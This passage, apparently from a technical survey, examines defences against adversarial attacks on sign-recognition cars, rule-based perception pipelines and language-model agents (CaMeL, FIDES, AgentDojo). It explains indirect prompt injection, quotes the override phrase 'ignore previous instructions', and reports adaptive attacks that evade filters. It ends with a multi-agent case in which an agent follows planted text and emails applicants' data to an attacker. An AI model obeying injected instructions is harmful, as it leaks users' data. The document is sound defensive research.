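The original attacks caused no violations at any of these speeds, while the redesigned ones caused them about 70% of the time on average. (The 10% result needed an extra adjustment to smooth the pattern.) Like SLIFER's signatures, the tracker protected the car against attackers who ignored it, but an adaptive attack removed most of the tracker's protection.

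The original attacks' zero violation rate also depends on hard braking. When Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the settings for FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the original attack caused no violations if the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Stopping from 35 mph then takes about 36 metres instead of 20, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack works best.

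The result did not hold for people either. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs before any redesign and in 82% afterwards.

### Sign memory in commercial cars

Production cars can keep a sign in memory much longer than a tracker does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from major brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign in every trial. These cars clear a sign from memory when they pass its position, however long that takes.

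This memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. Let $h_j$ be the chance that an attack hides a real sign throughout stretch $j$, and $a_j$ the chance that a fake sign registers there. If the stretches are independent,

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j).$$

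The memory acts as an OR combination over time, since one detection is enough. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed in every stretch, while a fake sign has to succeed only once, just as false alarms accumulate under OR. If each attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of five stretches, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and a fake sign about 97%.

A designer could shift this balance by storing a sign only after detections in several stretches. The table continues the example with five stretches.

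| Detections required | Hiding succeeds | Fake sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% |
| 2 | 19% | 81% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |

The right choice depends on whether a missed stop sign or a false speed limit would do more harm, so it could differ between types of sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used the formulas to recalculate the success rates of earlier attacks on research models. Three hiding attacks with full knowledge of the detector had average success rates of 57%, 87% and 48% per frame. Accounting for memory reduced these to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. In one pair of attacks from the same earlier paper, hiding a sign had looked more effective than faking one. After the correction, the fake sign had the higher success rate, at 88% against 45% for hiding, and 64% against 12% in transfer attacks.

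The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model in the cars, three times each. All the attacks aimed to hide a sign. Two combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The attacks' developers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Memory may explain part of that gap, but the results don't fit that explanation well. The car without sign memory resisted all six attacks, while the only car that any attack fooled did have memory. The attacks may have transferred poorly to detectors that nobody outside the companies has seen. Both successful attacks were against stop-sign detection on the same car, and nobody knows why the attacks on its speed-limit detection failed.

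Fake signs have succeeded more often in later tests on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate for artificially generated signs over repeated drives, with the cars' sign memory cleared between runs. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing warning. This result is consistent with the prediction that memory favours fake signs, but the test did not compare cars with and without memory.

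### From the simulator to the road

The gap between simulated success and success on the road varied across these studies. The success rate of the attack in *ControlLoc* fell from 98.1% on digital video to 77.5% with a printed patch. The walking attack's success rate fell much further, but the simulated attacker moved with computed precision and the tracker received perfect bounding boxes, so the simulated and physical results are for different attackers. On commercial cars, most hiding attacks failed completely, but one that had transferred between research models just 19% of the time succeeded in all three runs on one car.

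To simulate violation rates, Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted detections independently in each frame. Real misses probably come in longer runs, which would make it easier for an attack to outlast the tracker's memory. They measured detection with real signs and cameras but did not test braking in a real car, and they say the effect on real vehicles remains unclear.

Tests on real cars, in contrast, have unrealistic driving conditions. For safety, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at that speed, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph, so the cars had far more chances to detect and store each sign. The 6.7% success rate could therefore underestimate how often hiding a sign would work in normal driving. They also recorded what the car displayed to the driver, which doesn't show whether a car that acts on signs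 by itself would have stopped.

Closed-loop simulation, in which the car's reactions change what its sensors receive next, measures how the car drives. Ma and colleagues ran Apollo this way and report that their patch caused collisions or needless emergency stops in 81.3% of cases on average. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested cars that share data from lidar, a laser-based sensor. False data that made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, the car was still moving at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. A detector built for this attack flagged it in all 22 runs, including those in which the car still drove safely.

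*AD$^2$* (2026) uses closed-loop tests for systems in which a learned model largely replaces the separate steps of detection, tracking and planning. Its score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for violations, so a car that finishes 80% of its route and hits one pedestrian scores 40 out of 100. *MetAdv* (2025) connects a simulator to real driving hardware and whole vehicles, so researchers can run the same attack at each level and see where its success rate changes.

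## Logical rules that correct a model's answer, and proofs about the whole pipeline

A tracker compares a detector's output with its output for earlier frames. A system can also compare a model's output with those of other models run on the same image. If a classifier labels a sign "speed limit 50" while one detector finds an octagon and another finds the word STOP, at least one of the three is wrong. A rule that connects stop signs with octagons can help identify which.

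### Weighted rules in a probabilistic graph

Designers usually treat each model's output as a variable in a factor graph, a network in which each rule links the variables it mentions. Every rule $r$ has a weight $w_r$. For a possible answer $o$, let $f_r(o)=1$ if the answer is consistent with the rule and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$P(o)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_r w_r f_r(o)\Big).$$

The system computes the right-hand side for each possible answer, divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1, and returns the most probable answer. An answer that breaks a rule is still possible, but its probability relative to the alternatives falls by a factor of $e^{w_r}$. Designers want this flexibility because the models that supply the rules' inputs also make mistakes.

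With only two possible answers, the calculation reduces to adding log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Suppose an attacker has put stickers on a stop sign, and the classifier gives log-odds of 2 against "stop", which alone would make the probability of "stop" 0.12. A shape rule and a text rule each add 1.5 in favour, so the total is 1 and the probability of "stop" rises to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, which corrects the classifier's answer. The table shows what happens if the attacker also keeps the detectors from firing.

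| Shape detector | Text detector | Log-odds for "stop" | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | 1 | 0.73 |
| Silenced | Fires | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Silenced | Silenced | −2 | 0.12 |

For a single yes-or-no answer, this is a weighted score, much like the learned firewall scores. The rules determine which outputs count for or against an answer, and training determines how much each one counts. An attacker only has to fool enough components to outweigh the rest.

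In the second row, the system gives the wrong answer, but the text detector still disagrees with the classifier. Raising an alarm at any disagreement would detect this attack, but it would also produce the extra false alarms of an OR combination.

### Rules that support an answer and rules that oppose it

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a system of this kind for road signs. It combines a main classifier with auxiliary models that each recognise one simple property, and uses two kinds of rule.

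A permissive rule has the form "if the sign is octagonal, it is a stop sign". The auxiliary model supports the answer "stop" when it finds an octagon and has no effect otherwise. A preventative rule has the form "if it is a stop sign, it is octagonal". Failing to find an octagon then counts against "stop", and finding one has no effect.

The rules in the worked example were permissive. If the designer adds a preventative rule, also with weight 1.5, that uses the same shape detector, suppressing the detector both removes evidence for "stop" and adds evidence against it. The probability of "stop" then falls to 0.12 instead of 0.38. But preventative rules also make fake stop signs harder to create. If an attack on a round speed-limit sign gives log-odds of 2 in favour of "stop", preventative shape and text rules bring the total to −1 and the probability to 0.27. Sign memory in cars has the same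 trade-off.

### When the theorem promises an improvement

Gürel and colleagues measure accuracy as a weighted average over ordinary and attacked inputs. They describe each auxiliary model by a truth rate $\alpha$ and a false rate $\varepsilon$. For a permissive model, $\alpha$ is how often it fires when the right answer is "yes", and $\varepsilon$ is how often it does so when the right answer is "no". For a preventative model, $\alpha$ is how often it rules out "yes" when the right answer is "no", and $\varepsilon$ is how often it does so when the right answer is "yes".

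In the simplest case, there are $n$ auxiliary models of each kind with the same two rates, and attacks don't change those rates. The main model is right on every ordinary input and wrong on every attacked one, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. The system's accuracy is then at least

$$1-\exp\!\big(-n(\alpha-\varepsilon)^2\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, five models of each kind guarantee 83% and ten guarantee 97%. (The published formula has $2n$ in place of $n$, apparently because the proof counts $n$ votes when $2n$ models vote. With $n=100$, $\alpha=0.6$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, it would put the error rate below 0.04%, but the true rate is above 0.15%.)

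A large number of mediocre models can correct a main model that fails completely. This result assumes that the models' errors are independent given the correct answer, on both attacked and ordinary inputs. The same assumption often fails for layered defences.

A second theorem gives a condition under which the system beats the main model. Let $\alpha_*$ be the main model's weighted accuracy. Let $\gamma$ be the sum of the truth rates of one kind of auxiliary model, minus the sum of the false rates of the other kind, plus the main model's accuracy minus one half, all divided by $n+1$. The improvement is certain if

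$$\gamma>\sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha_*}}$$

on both ordinary and attacked inputs, whichever kind of model comes first in the subtraction.

This condition is hard to meet. It requires 11 auxiliary models of each kind when their rates are 0.8 and 0.2, ordinary and attacked inputs are equally common, and the main model is right on all ordinary inputs and 5% of attacked ones. With one of each kind, $\gamma$ can't exceed 0.75, so the condition fails for any main model with a weighted accuracy of 25% or more. The road-sign system has one permissive and one preventative rule for each type of sign. The theorem explains why more auxiliary models should help, but it doesn't guarantee that this system improves on its classifier.

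### KEMLP on road signs

Gürel and colleagues used 12 types of German road sign, with 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images. Their 18 auxiliary models receive only part of the picture. A conventional image-processing program called GrabCut separates the sign's border from its contents, an edge detector traces the outlines of the contents, and small neural networks then recognise shapes, arrows or digits.

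The main classifier is almost perfect on ordinary images, so training the weights on them would give it nearly all the weight. The researchers therefore flipped its output at random in a share of the training examples. They tried different shares and reported the best results, which used 20%, 40% or 80% depending on the type of test. An operator would have to choose one share without knowing which attack was coming. With the share fixed at 50%, KEMLP still did much better than the unprotected classifiers across 46 kinds of attack and image damage.

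KEMLP's most impressive result is for stop signs altered with stickers. The ordinary classifier recognised 5% of them, while KEMLP recognised 87.5%. The best existing defence, trained on images with small patches, recognised 90% by itself and 100% inside KEMLP. The test used only 40 images, with stickers added digitally.

The researchers also tried attacks that slightly alter every pixel. The "white-box" attack used full knowledge of the main classifier and targeted only that classifier. For the "black-box" attack, they trained a single network to imitate the whole pipeline's answers, attacked that network, and then used the altered images against the pipeline. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary classifier alone and inside KEMLP. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

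| Largest change to a pixel value | White-box: classifier | White-box: KEMLP | Black-box: classifier | Black-box: KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% | 81.2% | 89.8% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 60.5% | 76.2% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% | 37.6% | 56.1% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 24.3% | 37.5% |

KEMLP's cost on ordinary images is small in percentage points, but its errors rise from about 24 images to 67.

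KEMLP also helps against attacks it wasn't trained to resist. It raised accuracy from 27% to 63% under an attack that exploits JPEG compression, and from 34% to 63% under one that adds artificial fog. The patch-trained classifier, which did well against stickers, recognised only 29% of signs when an attack could change every pixel by up to 8, and KEMLP raised this to 68%.

KEMLP improved accuracy less for classifiers that were already robust, and occasionally lowered it. One adversarially trained classifier was right on 70.1% of images under the strongest black-box attack, and KEMLP reduced this to 68.4%.

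### Attacks that reach the auxiliary models

The white-box attack did not target the auxiliary models. An attacker can't compute gradients through GrabCut, so Gürel and colleagues attacked the main classifier directly and the whole pipeline only through the imitation. The 87.5% result against stickers therefore applies to an attacker who ignores the rules, as did the first results for SLIFER and for trackers.

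Attacking an imitation of the whole pipeline is a weak substitute for attacking the pipeline directly. At the largest pixel change, KEMLP classified 37.5% of images correctly when the attack targeted the imitation, and 26.1% when it targeted the main classifier. The two tests used different weights, so the comparison is rough. Even so, an attacker who knows every component should be able to do at least as much damage as one who knows only the main classifier.

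An attacker doesn't need gradients to attack GrabCut. They could search for adversarial examples without it and then test each candidate with it included, as in the feature-squeezing experiments, or try small changes along the edge of the sign until GrabCut segments the sign wrongly. Every auxiliary model depends on GrabCut, so a bad segmentation could disable the shape and text detectors together. The auxiliary models also have much the same network design as the main classifier, which makes transfer attacks more likely to work.

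KEMLP's results suggest that the auxiliary models don't fail independently of the main classifier. Both the stickers and the largest pixel changes made the main classifier wrong at least 95% of the time. KEMLP was still right on 87.5% of images with stickers, but on only 26.1% with the pixel changes. Since the main classifier was almost always wrong in both tests, most of the difference must come from the auxiliary models. The pixel test also used weights that favoured them more. The pixel attack was aimed only at the main classifier but apparently damaged the auxiliary models too, probably because changing every pixel disturbs outlines that a few stickers leave intact.

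*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that an attacker must fool several models and also make their wrong outputs fit the rules. This is true for an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. To turn a stop sign into "speed limit 50", for example, the attacker would have to produce a round border and the right digits. An attacker who only wants the car to miss the stop sign doesn't need outputs that fit another sign and can just suppress the outputs that indicate a stop sign.

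### Proving a limit for the whole pipeline

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the output by more than a stated amount. Experiments can only show how a system performs against the attacks tried.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, give certificates for systems in which several models feed a set of weighted rules. Let $R(X)$ be the probability that the pipeline assigns to an answer for input $X$. The certificate states that

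$$\lVert\eta\rVert\le C_I\ \Rightarrow\ |R(X+\eta)-R(X)|\le C_E,$$

where $\eta$ is the attacker's change and its size is again the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The proof first limits how far the change can move each model's output, then works out how far movements within those limits can shift the final answer.

For the limits on each model, Yang and colleagues use randomised smoothing. They add random noise to many copies of the input and average the model's outputs. The average can't change abruptly, because a slightly altered image and the original produce similar collections of noisy copies. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the average output, then after a change of size $C$ the new average $p'$ satisfies

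$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-C/\sigma\big)\ \le\ p'\ \le\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+C/\sigma\big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $p=0.9$ and $C=\sigma$, the new average is between 0.61 and 0.99, so the same answer still scores highest. If $C=2\sigma$, the average could be as low as 0.24.

The lower bound on the combined probability depends on how many models the attacker can affect. Suppose three models each give "stop" an average probability of 0.9, and the system adds their log-odds. With $C=2\sigma$, an attacker who affects only one model can't bring the combined probability below 0.96. If the same change affects all three, the lower bound is 0.03.

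In a simple vote like this, the certificate can't cover larger changes than the most robust model's own certificate. Beyond that size, every model's worst case favours the wrong answer, so their sum does too. The actual system may be harder to attack than the certificate suggests, because the change that most harms one model may do little to another, but limits computed separately for each model can't reflect this.

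### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

Most rule sets are more complicated than a vote because they also link the models' outputs to one another. The probability of an answer is then $Z_1/Z_2$, where $Z_2$ is the total weight of all combinations of true and false values for the variables, and $Z_1$ is the total weight of only the combinations that include the answer. There are about 34 million combinations with 25 variables and about $10^{49}$ with 163.

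Some graphs have a structure that makes it possible to compute the probability without listing every combination, but in general the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions. Nobody knows an efficient method for any of these problems. Yang and colleagues proved that checking robustness is at least as hard, because a program that could tell whether small changes keep the output within a given range could also be used, with enough queries, to compute the probability.

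They therefore compute a limit that is safe but may be too cautious. To bound $Z_1/Z_2$ from above, they let the attacker choose one set of changes for $Z_1$ and a different set for $Z_2$. A real attacker must use the same changes for both, so the true value can't exceed this limit. Additional terms penalise differences between the two sets, and a search over the sizes of these terms brings the limit closer to the true maximum. The method still needs exact values of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for each set of changes, which restricts it to small or conveniently structured graphs.

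### Certified results for primates and stock prices

Yang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 18 kinds of primate. They trained 25 models, one for each kind and one for each of seven larger groups such as "great ape". The rules state which groups contain which animals and which groups exclude each other. If an attack changes "gorilla" to "siamang", the answer conflicts with the output "great ape", because siamangs are lesser apes. The rules can't correct a change from "gorilla" to "chimpanzee", because it causes no such conflict.

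The table shows certified accuracy, the share of cases in which the output is correct and provably stays correct under any change of the given size. The noise level was 0.25.

| Size of change | Share of models attacked | With rules | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

The attacked models were chosen at random, and the others were assumed to be unaffected. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the pipeline, because all 25 models receive the same photograph and anyone who alters it affects all of them. The comparison also seems to favour the rules, because the single model's results barely change with the share of models attacked, which suggests that it counts as attacked in every row. When that share rises from 10% to 50%, the rules' advantage at the smaller change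 falls from 32 percentage points to 8. The study gives no primate results for an attack on all the models.

It does give such results for a different task, extracting share prices from 4,810 news articles. One language model finds the closing price, another the percentage change, and a third whether the price rose or fell. The rules require these three answers to agree. When an attack lowered every model's confidence in its preferred answer by 0.5, certified accuracy was 100% with the rules and 95% without them. For a reduction of 0.9, the figures were 59% and 38%.

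The attack changed the models' confidence scores directly, not the text. The result shows that the inference step tolerates large errors in its inputs, but it doesn't show how many words an attacker would have to change to cause such errors. Someone who writes the article might also find it easy to replace a single false price with a consistent set of false figures.

### Adding noise to the whole pipeline

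CARE, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, avoids the question of which models the attacker can reach. It applies randomised smoothing to the pipeline as a whole. For each noisy copy of the image, it runs all the models and the rules, records the final answer, and counts how often each answer wins. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the next $p_B$, no change smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

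can alter the smoothed pipeline's answer. The proof doesn't assume that the models fail independently or that any of them escapes the attack.

Smoothing requires thousands of runs per image, so inference has to be fast. CARE replaces exact inference with a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the links between variables. The network's running time grows in proportion to the number of links. Training alternates between fitting the network to the weighted rules and adjusting the rules' weights, and it also uses correct labels. The part of CARE that applies the rules is therefore a learned model. The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it obeys every rule.

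CARE used 1,590 rules to combine predictions of 50 species, 85 attributes such as "furry", and 28 larger groups on a collection of animal photographs. Zhang and colleagues certified 500 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table compares CARE's certified accuracy at the highest noise level, $\sigma=1$, with the best result among five methods that use no rules.

| Size of change | CARE | Best method without rules |
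|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0% | 62.2% |
| 1.0 | 78.2% | 45.4% |
| 2.0 | 61.8% | 36.0% |

CARE leads by 25 points when the attacker changes nothing and by 26 points at a change of 2.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognising very noisy images better, which makes larger certificates possible. A combination can gain in this way even when the attacker reaches every component, because the other models may still detect fur and stripes in a noisy image that confuses the species classifier.

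Neither extra models nor extra labels alone explain the lead. At a change of 2.0, an ensemble without rules reached 26.8%, and a single network that also learned the attributes reached 34.0%. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of feeding many specialised models into a second trained network.

The gain varied greatly between tasks. For images of 50 five-letter words, certified accuracy at a change of 0.5 rose from 24.8% to 73.6%. Recognising a few letters is often enough to identify the word in this task, because only 50 of nearly 12 million possible letter combinations occur. For road signs, accuracy at a change of 0.4 rose only from 83.3% to 84.4%.

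The certified changes are also small compared with what an attacker can do to a physical object, and none of these certificates would cover the stickers used against KEMLP. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in this research, a change of 2.0 can raise only four colour values from 0 to 1. A black sticker covering 20 by 20 white pixels is a change of about 35.

CARE also classified PDF files from a list of features that are present or absent. It raised certified accuracy from 22.6% to 54.5% against an attacker who can switch up to seven features. However, the seven-switch limit applies to features, and one edit to a file can change many of them. The certificate also offers no protection if the parser misses the malicious script.

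*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach. It uses probabilistic circuits, graphs built for fast exact inference, and returns a set of possible labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

### Rules that are true only in the test

A false rule can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and some of KEMLP's rules would be false on a real road. One permissive rule identifies roadworks signs by their red triangular border. This works because no other sign among the 12 types has that border, but German warning signs for bends, children and slippery roads also have it. To cover all 43 types in the full collection, the designers would need detectors for the symbols inside the triangle. Gürel and colleagues chose the smaller set because writing rules and building detectors for all the signs would take so much work.

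CARE's animal rules describe species, but a photograph may not show everything that is true of a species. A fox has a tail, for example, but the tail may be out of view. The collection lists attributes by species, so the model for "has a tail" was presumably trained to output "yes" for every fox. It can do this by recognising foxes, in which case it is partly a second species classifier and may fail when the first one does.

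Rules about language are even harder to make exact. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses weighted rules to filter messages to and from language models. It scores how likely a message is to belong to each of several categories, such as self-harm or violence. The rules then link the categories, for example "instructions for self-harm are self-harm" and "self-harm is unsafe". The filter can therefore flag a message with moderate scores in several related categories, even if no single score is high enough on its own.

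The first example rule is true by definition. The second has exceptions, such as a question from a nurse or a novelist, but a weight can only weaken the rule for everyone. Such rules are also permissive, so they add nothing when every category score is low. An attacker who disguises a request well enough may lower all the scores at once, since they all come from the same text. Language-model judges' misses overlap, which is a reason to expect this.

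## Fixed rules on what a language model's output may do

Instead of judging a message by its content, as R²-Guard does, a rule can restrict what a model's output is able to cause.

A language-model assistant that can read a user's email and send messages is most vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A content rule checks the text for signs of attack, for instance by blocking any email that contains "ignore previous instructions". An effect rule limits the assistant's actions regardless of the text, such as "send no message to an address the user did not supply". An attacker can evade the content rule by rewording the email, but not the effect rule, because it doesn't depend on the email.

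### Why an effect rule can hold when the model is fooled

Let $x$ be the text the attacker controls, $M(x)$ the action that the model proposes after reading it, and $H$ the set of harmful actions. Against a content filter $D$, the attacker needs a text with

$$D(x)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad M(x)\in H.$$

An effect rule is a program outside the model that carries out an action $a$ only if $R(a,c)=1$, where $c$ stands for facts such as the addresses the user typed. If no action in $H$ satisfies $R(a,c)=1$, the attack fails for every $x$. This condition doesn't depend on the model, so the rule prevents the harms it covers even if the attacker controls the model completely.

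This argument has three premises.

**The attacker can't write the facts in $c$.** An address in the user's request meets this condition, but an address in a stranger's email doesn't.

A fixed rule reliably prevents a harm only if it covers every route to that harm. An assistant that can't email strangers may still be able to open web pages, and it could send a secret to a page's owner by including it in the web address it requests. A rule that limits each refund to £50 still permits a hundred refunds of £50 unless the system also tracks and limits the total.

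People find it hard to check whether a rule is correct. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied how well people review changes to the rules that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time without the tool being tested and 93% of the time with it. The tool computes which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form. Language models could not replace it because their explanations of policies were fluent but not precise enough.

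### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL is a system from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti, Shumailov and others introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

1. A "privileged" language model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. It never sees the emails, web pages or files involved.
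2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result with a record of where the value came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs a piece of information from untrusted text, a second, "quarantined" model reads the text. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the tool's name, the arguments and their records to a policy, a hand-written function that allows or denies the call.

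If a user asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm, the privileged model writes a program that reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add another step, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the channel.

The attacker can still post a false address for Bob, and the quarantined model may return it. Only the policy can stop this. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter denies the call because the address came from the channel. But it would also deny the call without an attack, since Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The user would have to supply or confirm the address.

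CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to express requirements about a whole task, such as "close or escalate every open security ticket before finishing". Their extension converts the program into a set of states and checks every path through it before anything runs. If a path breaks a requirement, the privileged model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program. The check treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it can reject safe programs.

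### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. Attackers plant text in the data the agent reads to try to make the agent do something harmful. The benchmark measures the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

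*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all attacks, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Later tests support the security claim more than the performance claim. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models.

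CaMeL's performance depends partly on how well the tools are documented. Its privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the format. AgentDojo's standard descriptions leave out the format, and CaMeL's developers added it for their evaluation.

*AutoDojo* also compares content rules with effect rules under an adaptive attack. A language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds, and its only feedback is whether each version succeeded. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against agents running GPT-4o mini.

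| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions, with a model that also judges text | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls. The filters worked better with a model that was already harder to fool. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate of attacks on PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%.

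These filters are learned classifiers rather than written rules, but like any content check, they can miss a harmful instruction that looks legitimate. This weakness is worst when the user tells the agent to take its tasks from outside text. If the user writes "please do all the tasks on my to-do list", followed by a web address, a harmful instruction on that page can look like any other item on the list. On such tasks, 54.2% of adaptive attacks got past PIGuard, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Progent, DRIFT and a third system, ROPE, kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task.

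Progent and DRIFT often achieved this by permitting only tools that read data, so the agent couldn't have completed a to-do list that required anything else. Across all tasks, though, limiting actions did not always reduce the completion of ordinary tasks more than filtering text did. Progent and ROPE lowered the share completed by at most 7 percentage points, while PIGuard and ProtectAI cut it by a quarter to a half because they removed text that the agent needed. Ma and several of the same colleagues also developed ROPE, so its results need independent confirmation.

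### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces of data is trusted only if all of them are. Its permitted readers are the people who may read every piece:

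$$S_{xy}=S_x\cap S_y.$$

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks two rules before a tool call. For an action with consequences, both the decision to take it and its arguments must be trusted. A message may be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The second rule alone limits who can receive what, but it doesn't stop an attacker from causing a message to be sent. Designers can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing the message to quote a web page.

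CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program in advance, while FIDES's planning model chooses one step at a time and has access to the trusted results so far. FIDES replaces untrusted results with variable names, which the planner can pass to tools without access to the contents.

This creates a problem when the next step depends on untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. FIDES has a quarantined model answer yes or no, and shows the planner only that answer. An attacker controls at most one bit of what the planner learns, which is too little to carry an instruction. If the quarantined model chose among $n$ options instead, the attacker would control at most $\log_2 n$ bits. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable that goes directly to the calendar,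 so an attacker could still create a false meeting.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
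| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% under the same rules. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from 2024, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 percentage points to 16. But a better model can't recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

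AgentDojo's own checks counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on. Costa and colleagues reached the figure of zero by excluding cases in which a rule had blocked the action, the policy permitted the action, or the attack only changed some text. A user might still care about a summary that an attacker had altered.

The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. An operator has no list of the fields that attacks will use, and an attacker could exploit any field that the operator wrongly marked as trusted.

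FIDES tracks data that the agent copies, but not what an outsider can infer from its actions. If the agent writes to a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds some amount, the supplier learns something about the budget just by receiving a message. Costa and colleagues thought that preventing this would be too restrictive, because the agent could then do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading confidential data.

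### When one agent gives instructions to another

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. In a system of several agents, one agent's "user" may be another agent, whose request can contain text from an attacker. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

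The first two agents handled the planted text as data and kept to their programs. The coordinator then inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent without the label "untrusted". That agent's privileged model therefore treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that sent the applicants' data to the attacker, even though each agent had followed its rules.

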